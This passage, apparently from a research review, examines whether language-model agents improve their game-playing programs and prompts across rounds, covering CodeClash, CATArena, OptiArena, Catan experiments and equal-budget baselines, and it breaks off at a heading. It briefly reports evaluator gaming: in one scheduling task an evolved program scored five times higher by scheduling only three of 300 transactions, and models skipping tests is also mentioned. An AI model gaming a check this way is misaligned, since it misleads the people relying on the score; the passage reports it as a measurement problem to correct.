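The abstract states that "top models lose every round against expert human programmers", but this claim rests on a test of one model against one program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played ten tournaments against gigachad, the highest-ranked open-source RobotRumble program in October 2025. It lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games in them. Gigachad never changed, and no person took part during the matches. Gigachad is probably also the program at the top of the RobotRumble ladder. The result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can climb past nearly all the human-written programs and still lose every round to the best one.

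The ladders are the strongest evidence in CodeClash that models can improve a program over time. GPT-5 mini's code began as the weakest on the ladder and eventually beat almost every program on it. At seven rounds per opponent, a climb to rank 57 takes about 400 rounds, far more than the 15 in an ordinary tournament. The opponents also get harder in small steps. However, the score comes from the best of several runs, and the human-written programs were public, so a model may have remembered strong designs instead of working them out from its defeats.

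GPT-5 mini's success is surprising because it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played one another. Patience may help a model against a fixed target on a ladder, while every broken program hurts it at once in a tournament, but this is only a guess. Beating a series of fixed opponents seems to take a different ability from beating a rival that is also changing.

### Files that pile up

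A CodeClash model's folder is its only memory, so how it keeps its files affects what it can learn from earlier rounds. The models kept adding files at an almost constant rate, whereas programmers usually settle on a structure early and then refine the files they have. By the end of a tournament, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had created more than 30 files on average, GPT-5 had created 21 and o3 fewer than five. Claude never used 18 of its files after the round in which it created them, and GPT-5 did the same with 15.

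In one BattleSnake tournament, Claude's folder held 52 files after 15 rounds. Thirteen had names beginning with "analyze", and most of those did the same job on different logs. A single script that accepted any log would have been easier to improve and could have compared rounds. Writing a new script each time also makes the model less likely to find a pattern across several defeats.

The two models that abandoned the most files also had the highest ratings, so the clutter did little visible harm within 15 rounds. It could do more harm in a longer process, where the model must search more old files before every edit.

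The structure of a program can also deteriorate as an agent extends it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a test of agents that keep extending their own code, describes a tendency to patch new logic into existing functions instead of dividing the work among smaller ones. It weights each function by C × √L, where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines, and tracks how much of the total weight is in functions that are already complex. A function with 12 paths and 100 lines weighs 12 × 10 = 120, while four functions with three paths and 25 lines each weigh 15 apiece, or 60 together. Tangled code makes diagnosis harder because a change to one rule is more likely to alter another.

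### CATArena's improvement score

CodeClash ratings show which models win, but not how much their programs improve from round to round. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, first released in October 2025 and revised in early 2026) introduces a score to measure that improvement. Its agents write programs that play chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. Two other tasks are scored on code speed instead of wins. After each round, every agent receives the match logs, a league table and all its rivals' programs.

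Fu and colleagues keep every program from every round and play them against one another. The global performance of agent i in round n is the average result of its program from that round against all the other programs:

Gᵢⁿ = (1 / (MN − 1)) × Σ W

Here M is the number of agents, N is the number of rounds and W is the win rate against one other program. With six agents and four rounds, each average covers 23 other programs. A later program can raise its average only by doing better against this fixed group, so the measure shows improvement even when rivals improve at the same speed.

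The improvement score is the slope of the straight line that best fits G over the rounds. For four rounds it simplifies to

S = 0.3 × (G⁴ − G¹) + 0.1 × (G³ − G²)

where the raised numbers are rounds, not powers. Suppose an agent's programs score 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. The slope is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.04, a gain of about four percentage points per round.

If the fourth program crashed and scored zero, the slope would become 0.3 × (−0.40) + 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.14. Fu and colleagues chose a fitted line because it is less sensitive to a single failure than the difference between the first and last scores. But with only four rounds, the first and last still count three times as much as the middle two, so one broken program at the end can turn a promising record into a poor one.

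### Falling scores in chess

In the main comparison, six base models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran in the same simple scaffold. The table shows their improvement scores in the four games.

| Model | Chess | Gomoku | Hold'em | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.061 | +0.030 | +0.072 | +0.062 |
| DeepSeek | 0.000 | +0.014 | +0.006 | 0.000 |
| Doubao | −0.214 | −0.046 | −0.011 | +0.013 |
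| Gemini | −0.158 | +0.156 | +0.024 | −0.083 |
| GPT | −0.044 | +0.012 | +0.025 | −0.095 |
| Qwen3 | −0.187 | −0.196 | +0.019 | +0.003 |

In chess, five of the six models got worse. The sixth, DeepSeek, scored zero in the first round and did not improve. In a second group, made up of four commercial coding agents and the best simple one, three of the five also got worse at chess. Better scaffolds often produced better first programs but were not clearly better at improving them.

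Fu and colleagues think that chess is too complex for the models to draw useful lessons from the feedback. The size of the declines suggests that some of the revised programs may also have stopped working or run out of time. A slope of −0.214 is a fitted fall of 64 percentage points over three revisions, and a slightly worse strategy would be unlikely to cause so large a drop. If the programs did break or time out, the model still failed to test its changes, but that wouldn't show that it had misunderstood chess.

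Results look better in the other three games, where 12 of 18 slopes are positive. But scores often rose and fell between rounds, and Fu and colleagues observe that agents frequently replaced a good strategy with a worse one. A scaffold that kept the best program so far would prevent much of this loss.

Fu and colleagues also extended Gomoku and one of the code-speed tasks to seven rounds. Most of the gains came before round four. After that the rankings settled and most agents stopped improving, which they attribute to the limits of the base models' reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only two tasks, and agents that read one another's code may also run out of new ideas to borrow.

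The individual slopes are uncertain because each main run was a single chain, in which a model wrote one first program and revised it once per round without ever starting again. When Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times, the code varied but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. This supports the ranking, but it is less helpful for judging the slopes, which depend on differences between successive programs by the same model. In a second chain, Gemini could gain much less in Gomoku, or Claude could improve in chess.

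### Revising with and without rivals' code

An agent that sees its rivals' programs can improve by copying them, without learning why its own program lost. Fu and colleagues therefore had the models write their second program again with access to their own results and logs but not to rivals' code. The table gives the global performance of each program in Gomoku.

| Model | First program | Second, without rivals' code | Second, with rivals' code |
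|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
| Doubao | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 |
| Gemini | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 |
| GPT | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 |

Five of the six models got worse when they had only their own defeats to learn from, and the six models' average score fell from 0.58 to 0.49. The declines for GPT and Qwen3 are too small to mean much, but Doubao's program went from winning most of its games to winning almost none. Gemini's score more than tripled.

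When the models were given their rivals' code, five of the six again got worse, and the average fell to 0.44. Only Claude improved, and it did much better than it had without the code. In the code-speed task, three of the six models improved with rivals' code and three improved without it, though they weren't the same three. Fu and colleagues conclude that most models still rely mainly on reflection about their own results. Their figures give little evidence that such reflection works, since models improved through reflection alone in only four of 12 cases.

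This is CATArena's most direct support for the sceptical view, because the models had complete logs and failed to use them. But each figure comes from one program and describes only the first revision. Some models recovered later. Gemini's second program in the main run did badly at Gomoku, but Gemini had the best slope of all six models over four rounds. The test also had no control in which the model wrote a second program without feedback. If such programs also tended to score lower, the feedback would not be the cause of the decline.

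### Models that did improve

Average performance rose over the rounds in five of CATArena's six tasks, all but chess, and this is some evidence for self-evolution. The correlation between round number and average score was 0.79 in one of the code-speed tasks, 0.75 in hold'em and 0.42 in Gomoku. With only four rounds, however, a correlation must reach about 0.95 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Some of the progress also came from imitation. In hold'em, where average scores rose most steadily among the games, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own methods and copied a rival's.

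Individual cases are more persuasive. The commercial agent Codex had a positive slope in four of its five tasks, including chess. In hold'em, Claude began with a simple formula, studied how the leading programs bet and then wrote a strategy that adjusted to its opponents. It had the highest slope among the six simple agents in that game. In the development logs, it searched the tournament reports for the strongest rivals and planned specific changes, so at least some gains came from interpreting the evidence sensibly.

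Another reply is that all these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *LLM Skirmish* (2026), a tournament from February, used somewhat newer ones. Five models wrote scripts for a real-time strategy game and revised them over five rounds after seeing their match results. The organisers then had all 125 scripts from five tournaments play each other, much as in CATArena. Between the first and last rounds, the average win rate rose by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

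The fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the best scripts in the first round, with a win rate of 70%, but averaged only 15% over the next four. It had loaded more of the earlier results into its context than any other model, and the organisers suspect that the amount of text hurt its performance. It would have done far better if it had ignored the results and resubmitted its first script. GPT-5.2 had a milder version of the problem. One of its fifth-round scripts, which had grown to 39 helper functions, ranked in the bottom tenth of all scripts.

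Each model's average for a round covers only five scripts, and the test opponents came from the same tournaments, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. But the results weaken the claim that models generally fail to learn between rounds, as do the gains from note-taking that Epoch AI measured in October 2026 with models about a year newer than those in CodeClash. There is strong evidence that the models of 2025 misread their defeats, but it is not yet known whether the leading models of late 2026 invent causes or skip tests as often.

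### Testing the diagnosis

Research outside games suggests that models have a distinct weakness in finding the cause of a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the agent fail. Models do poorly at this when they just read the record and answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a similar result on the Who&When benchmark, where even leading models seldom identified the right step. A lost game is often even harder to diagnose, because it may have no single decisive error. For example, a Catan player can lose through a poor opening settlement, two doubtful trades and bad dice rolls.

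Models are better at fixing a fault once they know what it is. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on locating errors in reasoning, cites earlier experiments in which models had trouble finding their mistakes but revised their answers more accurately when told the cause. The poker player similarly followed human advice well but struggled to work out its own. If diagnosis is the weakest step, improving it should make the whole self-improvement cycle more effective.

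Training may help with this. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, trained a small open model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's BattleSnake records, in which Claude had rewritten its reasoning to separate what it observed from what it planned to do. In rounds where no program collapsed, the trained model beat its untrained version nine to three, with one tie, and lost all 15 rounds to Claude. Another version, trained to favour records in which agents checked their edits, lost to the untrained model six to three. The samples are small, and two early variants of the more successful method lost 12 rounds to one. This approach also changes the model's weights, so it is not self-evolution.

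A scaffold can instead treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it. *CARE* (2026) describes this for customer-service agents. When a conversation fails, the system replays it several times, changing only the model, its instructions or its tools each time. If no replay isolates the cause, the system records several causes or marks the cause as unknown. This avoids teaching the model to work around a fault that lies elsewhere.

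The same idea would work for Catan, because Catanatron can replay the starting conditions of a game. If a model attributes a defeat to building cities late, the scaffold could change only the rule about cities and play several hundred games from the same seeds as before. If the win rate stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong or unimportant, and the agent can discard it before it enters the next program.

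## Whether the gains exceed luck and extra computation

Replaying games can test one explanation of one defeat, but it can't show whether the evolved player is better overall or whether the evolution cycles made it better. A higher average may come from lucky dice. Even if the player is stronger, that may be only because the system made ten attempts while its rival made one.

### What ten games can show

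Against AlphaBeta, PromptEvolver won one game in ten with GPT-4o and one in ten with Claude 3.7, while the hand-written prompts never won. Ten games give only a rough idea of a win rate, and a 95% confidence interval measures how rough. It contains every true win rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. A true rate p counts as compatible if the observed share of wins w, over n games, satisfies

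|w − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate. Rates from about 2% to 40% pass this test for one win in ten, and rates from 0 to 28% pass for no wins in ten. Across many experiments, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The two ranges overlap so much that one win against none is hardly evidence of a difference. A player that wins 10% of its games in the long run still has a 35% chance of losing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Pooling results from the three base models strengthens the evidence slightly. PromptEvolver won two of 30 games, and the two hand-written prompts won none of 60. If those two wins were distributed at random among the 90 games, there would be about an 11% chance that both were PromptEvolver's.

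Victory points are more informative than wins because every game produces a score, while wins are rare. The tables in Belle and colleagues' paper give only averages, without the game-to-game variation needed to judge how reliable those averages are. If the standard deviation is two points per game, the difference between two ten-game averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.9 points, and gaps below about 1.8 points could easily be chance. Claude 3.7's gain of 3.1 points over the better hand-written prompt is well above that threshold, but GPT-4o's gain of 0.6 is well below it. With the same standard deviation, each player would need about 175 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.6 points.

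### Picking the best of several versions

These calculations assume that the player was not chosen for its results in the games being counted. A system that tests many versions and reports the highest score breaks that assumption.

Suppose ten equally good Catan players each play ten games, and their scores have a standard deviation of one point per game. Luck alone then gives each player's average a standard deviation of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 points. The highest of the ten averages is, on average, 1.54 times that, or about 0.49 points, above the players' true expected score. This lead tends to disappear in the top player's next ten games.

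In the main Catan results, AgentEvolver beat random play by 0.33 to 0.46 points. Belle and colleagues describe a test procedure in which AgentEvolver's score comes from the same ten games used to pick the best program. If the assumed spread of one point is about right, luck and selection could account for the whole lead.

The conflicting appendix scores are harder to attribute to luck. In those scores, the programs lead random play by 1.7 to 3.8 points, more than selecting among ten versions would produce unless scores vary a great deal. Their lead over the hand-written prompts is less certain. Subtracting 0.49 points for selection lowers GPT-4o's score from 4.50 to 4.01, barely above the 3.80 of its better hand-written prompt. Mistral Large's score falls from 4.00 to 3.51, slightly below BaseAgent's 3.60. Only Claude 3.7's program, at 6.10, keeps a clear lead.

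PromptEvolver avoids this bias by reporting the chosen prompt's score on ten new games rather than on the five used to choose it. The score may still be off in either direction, but it no longer tends to be too high. If the system passed over a better prompt, though, the new games can't correct that choice.

### Lucky scores in longer searches

Real versions are not all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. When the versions' errors are independent, the score of the best one is too high by an average of

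(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of versions (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16). For ten equally good Catan players, h² is zero and the formula gives the 0.49 points mentioned above. If the players' true averages also had a spread of half a point, the top player would appear 0.91 points better than average, and about 0.65 points of that would be real.

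Hu and Tang studied this problem outside games. Small Qwen models from Alibaba repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries, or solving school mathematics problems. In each cycle, the model wrote four new versions, and the scaffold kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection questions. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 questions that the process had never used.

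The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Many of the gains were still real. On the question-sorting task, the final instructions were 14 to 24 points more accurate than the one-sentence instruction the models started with. But most of the useful change came early. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace, depending on the model and task. This fits the sceptical view that most edits are poor guesses and much of the improvement comes from selecting the better ones.

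GEPA, a popular prompt-rewriting system, also overestimated its gains in these tests. With 16 selection questions, its own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points in question sorting, but the real gain was 19.2. For the bank queries, they implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

Accepting a new version only if its lead was statistically significant did more harm than good over complete runs. In question sorting, a standard significance test rejected many real improvements, so the two models finished 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than they did by simply keeping whichever version scored better. Separately scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions worked better. This removed the average bias in the estimated gain with about a tenth of the original amount of testing, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

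Noise of this kind also affects strategy games. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for a maritime capture-the-flag contest between teams of three, and compared scores from three games per opponent with scores from 20 to 40 games. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 means both scores rank the programs identically and 0 means no relationship. Choosing programs by their three-game scores was therefore little better than choosing at random.

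The reported p-value of 0.69 implies that Li and colleagues compared only about 16 programs, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.6. The correlation would also be low for any short test if the programs were nearly equal in strength. Another experiment suggests that the noise made the final program worse. When the researchers removed the longer tests from the process, the final program's combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.385, although they ran this version only once.

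*OptiArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models edit game-playing programs, also uses three-game tests during the search. The chosen program then plays 50 new games in each of three final tests, so lucky wins during the search don't inflate its final score. With 50 games, the margin of error around a 50% win rate is still about 14 percentage points. The search may also discard its best program after an unlucky three-game test.

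### Ten attempts against one

Even a gain that holds up over hundreds of new games may have little to do with learning from defeats. Language models vary in what they write, so ten attempts will usually include one that plays better than a typical attempt. Retesting the player removes the effect of lucky dice but not the advantage from extra attempts, which the agent could have obtained without reading any game records.

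*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) gives a clear example, from outside games, of extra computation improving results. GPT 5.6 Sol rewrote mathematical descriptions of puzzles and scheduling problems so that a solver could handle them faster. It improved 64 of 150 test cases with one attempt per problem. With five independent attempts, no feedback between them, and a test to pick the best, it improved 101.

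Extra computation helps only as far as the evaluator can identify good results. Going from ten attempts to 20 did not increase the number of improved cases, which was 110 with ten and 106 with 20. Always choosing the best of the 20 attempts would have improved 128. The test used to choose among them had only three training cases per problem, so it often missed the best version.

An equal-budget comparison separates learning from extra attempts by giving the self-evolving agent and a simpler rival the same number of model calls, tests or dollars. Only the self-evolving agent uses the results of earlier games in the intended way. The static baselines in the Catan experiments don't allow this comparison, because PromptEvolver played 50 games and wrote a series of prompts before its final test, while BaseAgent and StructuredAgent had no development budget.

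### Two simple rivals

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, proposed two rivals for systems that evolve programs.

Smith used independent sampling as a baseline in the DNA experiments, generating many programs from the same prompt without feedback and picking the best with a test.

In sequential conditioned sampling, the model first writes a batch of independent programs. The prompt for each program in the next batch then includes a few programs from the previous batch, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. In the mathematical tests, each batch had 20 programs, each prompt after the first batch included three earlier programs and their scores, and the process restarted after ten batches. The method makes no model calls to analyse why earlier programs did badly.

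The researchers compared these methods with specialised systems in four areas, none of them games. The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, which maintains several populations of programs and has rules for choosing which ones to develop.

| Area | Budget for each method | Specialised system | Independent sampling equal or better | Conditioned sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 problems |
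| Data science contests | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 contests | 6 of 10 contests |
| Optimisation programs | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 problems | 8 of 10 problems |
| Scaffolds for mathematics questions | About 50 to 90 tests of scaffolds | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

In every area, at least one simple method matched or beat the specialised system. This is strong evidence that much of the complexity in such systems is unnecessary, although Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem.

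It is weaker evidence against learning from earlier attempts. Independent sampling lost eight of the ten data science contests, and conditioned sampling, which builds on earlier programs, won most of them. In those contests, both methods also needed an extra step in which the model read error messages and repaired its code until it ran. First attempts almost never worked, because the instructions left out details of the data and the computer.

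Luck is also a problem in the scaffold results. Each system designed series of model calls for answering competition questions and chose the design that scored best on 90 question runs. All the chosen designs did more than 10% worse on new questions, while a simple hand-made scaffold that takes a majority vote lost only about 5%. The chosen designs' scores also fell when the researchers repeated the selection test with more runs. To address this, they tested every design briefly and then retested the top fifth more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as testing every design thoroughly. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer majority vote.

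Even with equal budgets, a comparison can be unfair if the methods' prompts differ. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method the same plain prompt. For another problem, they changed the mathematical formulation to allow a wider range of solutions, and all three methods then improved on the previous best result. The new formulation produced a larger gain than any of the search methods had achieved with the old one.

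HexMachina's adapter changes what a short Catan program can do, so a sampler with the same adapter might also write much better players than AgentEvolver did.

### Hill Sampling's reply

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, agree that elaborate systems are often unnecessary, but argue that the two simple alternatives leave out something important. At each step of their method, the model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of the best program so far, and the highest scorer replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The method does not analyze failures or keep an archive of other programs.

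They tested it on three mathematical problems: packing circles, a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, and Paul Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. They write that Gideoni and colleagues' baselines did worse than the specialised systems on these problems. The published scores only partly support this. On the sets problem, both baselines did better than ShinkaEvolve but worse than AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, which probably had a much larger budget.

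Beck and colleagues' own experiments are a better test, because each method used the same model and the same number of replies on a given problem. Hill Sampling beat repeated edits of the original program in circle packing and had the best result in the overlap problem. In the problem about sets, all the methods reached the same top score. These results support building on successful programs, at least for two of the three problems. The advantage doesn't depend on analyzing failures, since the method only requires identifying the program that scored best.

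Beck and colleagues also tried several additions to the method on the overlap problem, including separate populations, deliberately varied examples and the output from running each program. None produced a significant improvement. The result for program output is some evidence against the idea that detailed feedback drives self-evolution, but the output of a short numerical program may be much less useful than a record of a hundred turns of Catan.

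Hill Sampling would need changes before it could work in a dice game, because it stores the best score so far and never retests the program that earned it. This is reasonable in circle packing, where a valid arrangement has an exact score. But if 512 equally good Catan players each played ten games, the highest average score would overstate that player's strength by almost a full point, assuming the same one-point spread as before. The lucky winner would then keep its place against stronger players. Retesting the current best player with every new batch would reduce the problem.

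### What counts as an equal budget

Many comparisons give each method the same number of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed that this favours evolution. A prompt for evolving code contains the current program and parts of earlier ones, while a prompt for an independent attempt contains only the task. In 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, an evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one used 4,000 to 6,000, about a sixth as many on average.

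The difference matters because the best result tends to improve with more attempts. If the quality of independent programs follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Generating 60 independent programs takes roughly as many tokens as evolving ten, and the best of those 60 will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

The researchers compared three evolution methods with independent sampling on five tasks, giving 15 comparisons. With the same number of tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 comparisons and marginally behind in one. It was ahead by 23 to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good solution kept improving it on that problem, while on the other tasks a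 fresh attempt was almost as good.

Counting tokens instead of programs reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, despite the sixfold price difference. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have increased evolution's advantage.

Checking what the programs did changed the results more than accounting for token use. In a scheduling task, one evolved program scored five times as high as the best independently generated one by scheduling only three of 300 transactions. When the researchers required programs to schedule all 300, the lead shrank to 2%. A search that tests thousands of programs is good at finding mistakes in its evaluator as well as good solutions.

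The number of runs also affects which method seems best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares three methods on a data transfer task. One method came last when each had a single run, but first when each could keep the best of 40. Belle and colleagues report one result for each Catan design and base model, so their ranking of the designs could also change with more runs.

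Some elaborate methods keep their advantage when costs are equal. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) saved tokens in *TurboEvolve* by having the model write several different programs in one reply, so that one long prompt serves them all. The number of programs per reply rises when progress stops and falls when every recent reply has brought an improvement. The team reports better results than other evolution methods at the same cost, both on mathematical problems and on code for graphics processors.

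The right unit for comparing computation in Catan depends on the kind of player. Writing a program takes most of the computation, so it makes sense to compare programs by tokens. With a prompted player, most of the computation goes into playing the games. Sixty independent prompts would need six times as many test games as ten evolved ones, so the computation saved in writing them would hardly matter.

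### Equal budgets in games

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on equal budgets in games and on programming and similar technical tasks. The technical tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The base models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and each method had a budget of five rounds.

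When the agents had no access to the tests that decide whether a task is done, a single attempt with the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time. Making five attempts and letting the model choose among them raised this to 72.3%. Evolving the scaffold over five rounds gave 67.4%, slightly below the single attempt. The five-point gap between the highest and lowest rates amounts to only four or five tasks, so the exact order is uncertain, but evolution clearly did not justify its extra computation.

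In games, by contrast, a scaffold that the agent rewrote for the particular game beat a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, and by 11% on the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench. The agent with the fixed scaffold made repeated attempts within the same budget, each time with a summary of its previous attempt. It could therefore also learn from failure, but it could not rewrite its scaffold.

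This is the best evidence so far that self-evolution in games can achieve more than the same computation spent on retries. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit self-evolution because they are hard enough to leave room for improvement, behave in ways the model hasn't seen before and give detailed feedback during play. Catan is hard enough and gives detailed feedback, but models know its rules and strategy from their training. The percentages are relative gains, which can look large when the starting score is low. ARC-AGI-3 also has no opposing player, and self-evolution was compared there with repeated refinement rather than independent sampling.

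Tests in strategy games only approximate an equal-budget comparison. In *Strategist*, each method produced the same number of new strategies, but all of them revised earlier ones. Li and colleagues gave three evolution systems the same number of rounds, but note that their own system used more computation because it also ran the longer tests. In the browser games of Qiu and colleagues, the best of four separate development runs beat a team of four that shared its work under the same limits. That result favours independence between runs, although each run still learned from its own attempts.

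PromptEvolver lacks a baseline that would be simple to build. Claude 3.7 would write ten Catan prompts without seeing any game records, and these would go through the same tests as PromptEvolver's prompts. The best prompt from each method would then play fresh games against AlphaBeta. If the two did equally well, the analysis of defeats would have added nothing over writing ten prompts without game records and keeping the best.

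For a fair comparison with AgentEvolver, the sampler should also receive error messages and be able to repair crashes, as the simple methods did in the data science contests, because the simulator was undocumented. It should not receive information about who won or why. Both methods would use the same number of tokens, and their best programs would then play several hundred new games.

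## Whether the gains survive strong starting programs and new opponents

A self-evolving agent can beat a rival with the same budget and still have learned very little about the game. It may only have fixed obvious faults in a poor starting program, or learned how the opponents play because it tested every version against the same ones.

### Weak and competent starting programs

In the September 2026 benchmark *OptiArena*, twelve language models, all released by May 2026, edit programs for five games. The games include Breakthrough, in which players race to move a piece across an 8-by-8 board, and Hex, in which they try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each model works on every game twice, once starting from a weak program and once from a competent one.

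| Game | Weak program | Competent program |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Picks the move that looks best at once | Alpha-beta search, as deep as time allows |
| Othello | Flips as many discs as possible | Alpha-beta search, as deep as time allows |
| Hex | Measures the shortest connection, without search | Looks ahead from the most promising moves |
| Connect 4 | Simple search that favours the centre column | Alpha-beta search with a better scoring function |
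| 2048 | Follows a fixed order of directions | Search that averages over the random new tiles |

The model edits the program five times. Each time, it receives an earlier version, the rules, a summary of results and a few recorded games, and writes a complete new file. It never sees the reference program that determines the score. After the fifth edit, the scaffold picks the version with the best development results, which can be the unedited starting program. That version plays 50 games under the conditions used in development, 50 held-out games from new starting positions, and 50 in a harder setting. The results below are from the held-out games.

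For Breakthrough, the score is a gap-closing ratio:

(P_final − P_weak) / (P_competent − P_weak)

P is a program's win rate against the same opponent. A ratio of 0 means no progress, 1 means the edited program has caught up with the competent one, and a negative ratio means it has become worse. The weak Breakthrough program won none of its games and the competent one won 12%, so an edited program that wins 8% has a ratio of 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67. Two models reached 1.33, which corresponds to eight wins in 50 games, compared with six for the competent program. Luck could easily produce that difference.

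The ratio can't be calculated for Othello and Hex because both starting programs lost every game, making the denominator zero. For these two games, the score is the share of moves that match those of a strong specialist program. Connect 4 is a solved game, so its score is the share of optimal moves. For 2048, the scale runs from 0 for the weak program to 1 for a stronger hidden one.

### What five edits achieved

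The table shows how many of the twelve models ended with a program that scored better than, the same as, or worse than their starting program. For competent programs, the two-player games are scored by win rate.

| Game | Weak start: better / same / worse | Competent start: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 4 / 8 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 4 |
| Connect 4 | 2 / 9 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 10 |
| Othello | 2 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 12 / 0 |
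| Hex | 2 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 0 |
| 2048 | 11 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 4 |
| Total | 21 / 36 / 3 | 15 / 27 / 18 |

*OptiArena* concludes that models improve weak programs more consistently than competent ones. But more than half of the improvements to weak programs came from 2048, where the starting program didn't search and five models ended up ahead of the hidden reference. In the other four games, only 10 of 48 weak programs scored higher. The labels for Hex are also doubtful, since a program that matched 2% of the specialist's moves counts as improved and one that matched 9% counts as unchanged.

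The models did make substantial changes to the weak programs. The scaffold chose an edited version in 54 of the 60 runs. In 24 of those 54, the model had added a well-known algorithm, and in the other 30 it had extended the program's own rules of thumb. For example, Gemma 4 gave the Breakthrough program a two-move alpha-beta search. Some of these changes may have improved the programs in ways the scores didn't measure. The weak Connect 4 program apparently already chose an optimal move about 81% of the time, which left limited room for a higher score.

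With competent starting programs, 18 of 60 results (30%) were lower than the baseline, but the models did damage less often than that. The scaffold kept the starting program unedited in 47 runs, accepted a harmful edit in five, and accepted a helpful edit in eight. At least 13 of the 18 declines must therefore be differences between two measurements of the same program, and at least seven of the 15 rises are not real improvements.

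Chance could explain some of the ten declines in Connect 4, which range from 4 to 16 percentage points. The competent program's win rate in calibration was near 18%. At that rate, the difference between two 50-game results typically varies by about 8 points. If the baseline had a lucky set of games, most of the twelve models would appear to have made the program worse.

Models therefore seldom improved competent programs. Othello and Hex provide no evidence on this, because the competent programs won no games before or after editing. In the other three games, eight of 36 runs ended with a helpful edit. A few gains were too large to be luck. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the win rate by 36 percentage points in Connect 4, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised it by 34 in Breakthrough. Few edits were harmful, partly because the scaffold could fall back on the original program, which the CodeClash scaffold could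 not do.

### Why good programs are harder to improve

The edits suggest an explanation. A weak program often lacks a standard search algorithm, which a language model can write from memory. A competent program already has one, so improving it further depends on finding its specific flaws.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best edit to the competent 2048 program kept the search and changed the scoring function, counting the points from merging tiles and cutting the weight on empty squares from 270 to 10. GLM-4.7 instead rewrote the competent Connect 4 program from scratch. A comment in its code shows that it was guessing how the game represents moves, and the win rate fell by 16 percentage points. Two of the eight helpful edits added a known algorithm, compared with four of the five harmful ones. This is a small number of edits, but the pattern fits the view that diagnosis is the weak step, since an agent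 needs good evidence from its games to know which weight to change.

More attempts did not help in an extra experiment, where the median change in a competent program's performance stayed at about zero with 10 and 15 edits. Similarly, most gains in CATArena came in the early rounds. The main experiment ran each combination of model, game and starting program only once, so its rankings of individual models are unreliable. The strongest models of late 2026 might find more ways to improve competent programs.

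### Familiar games under other names

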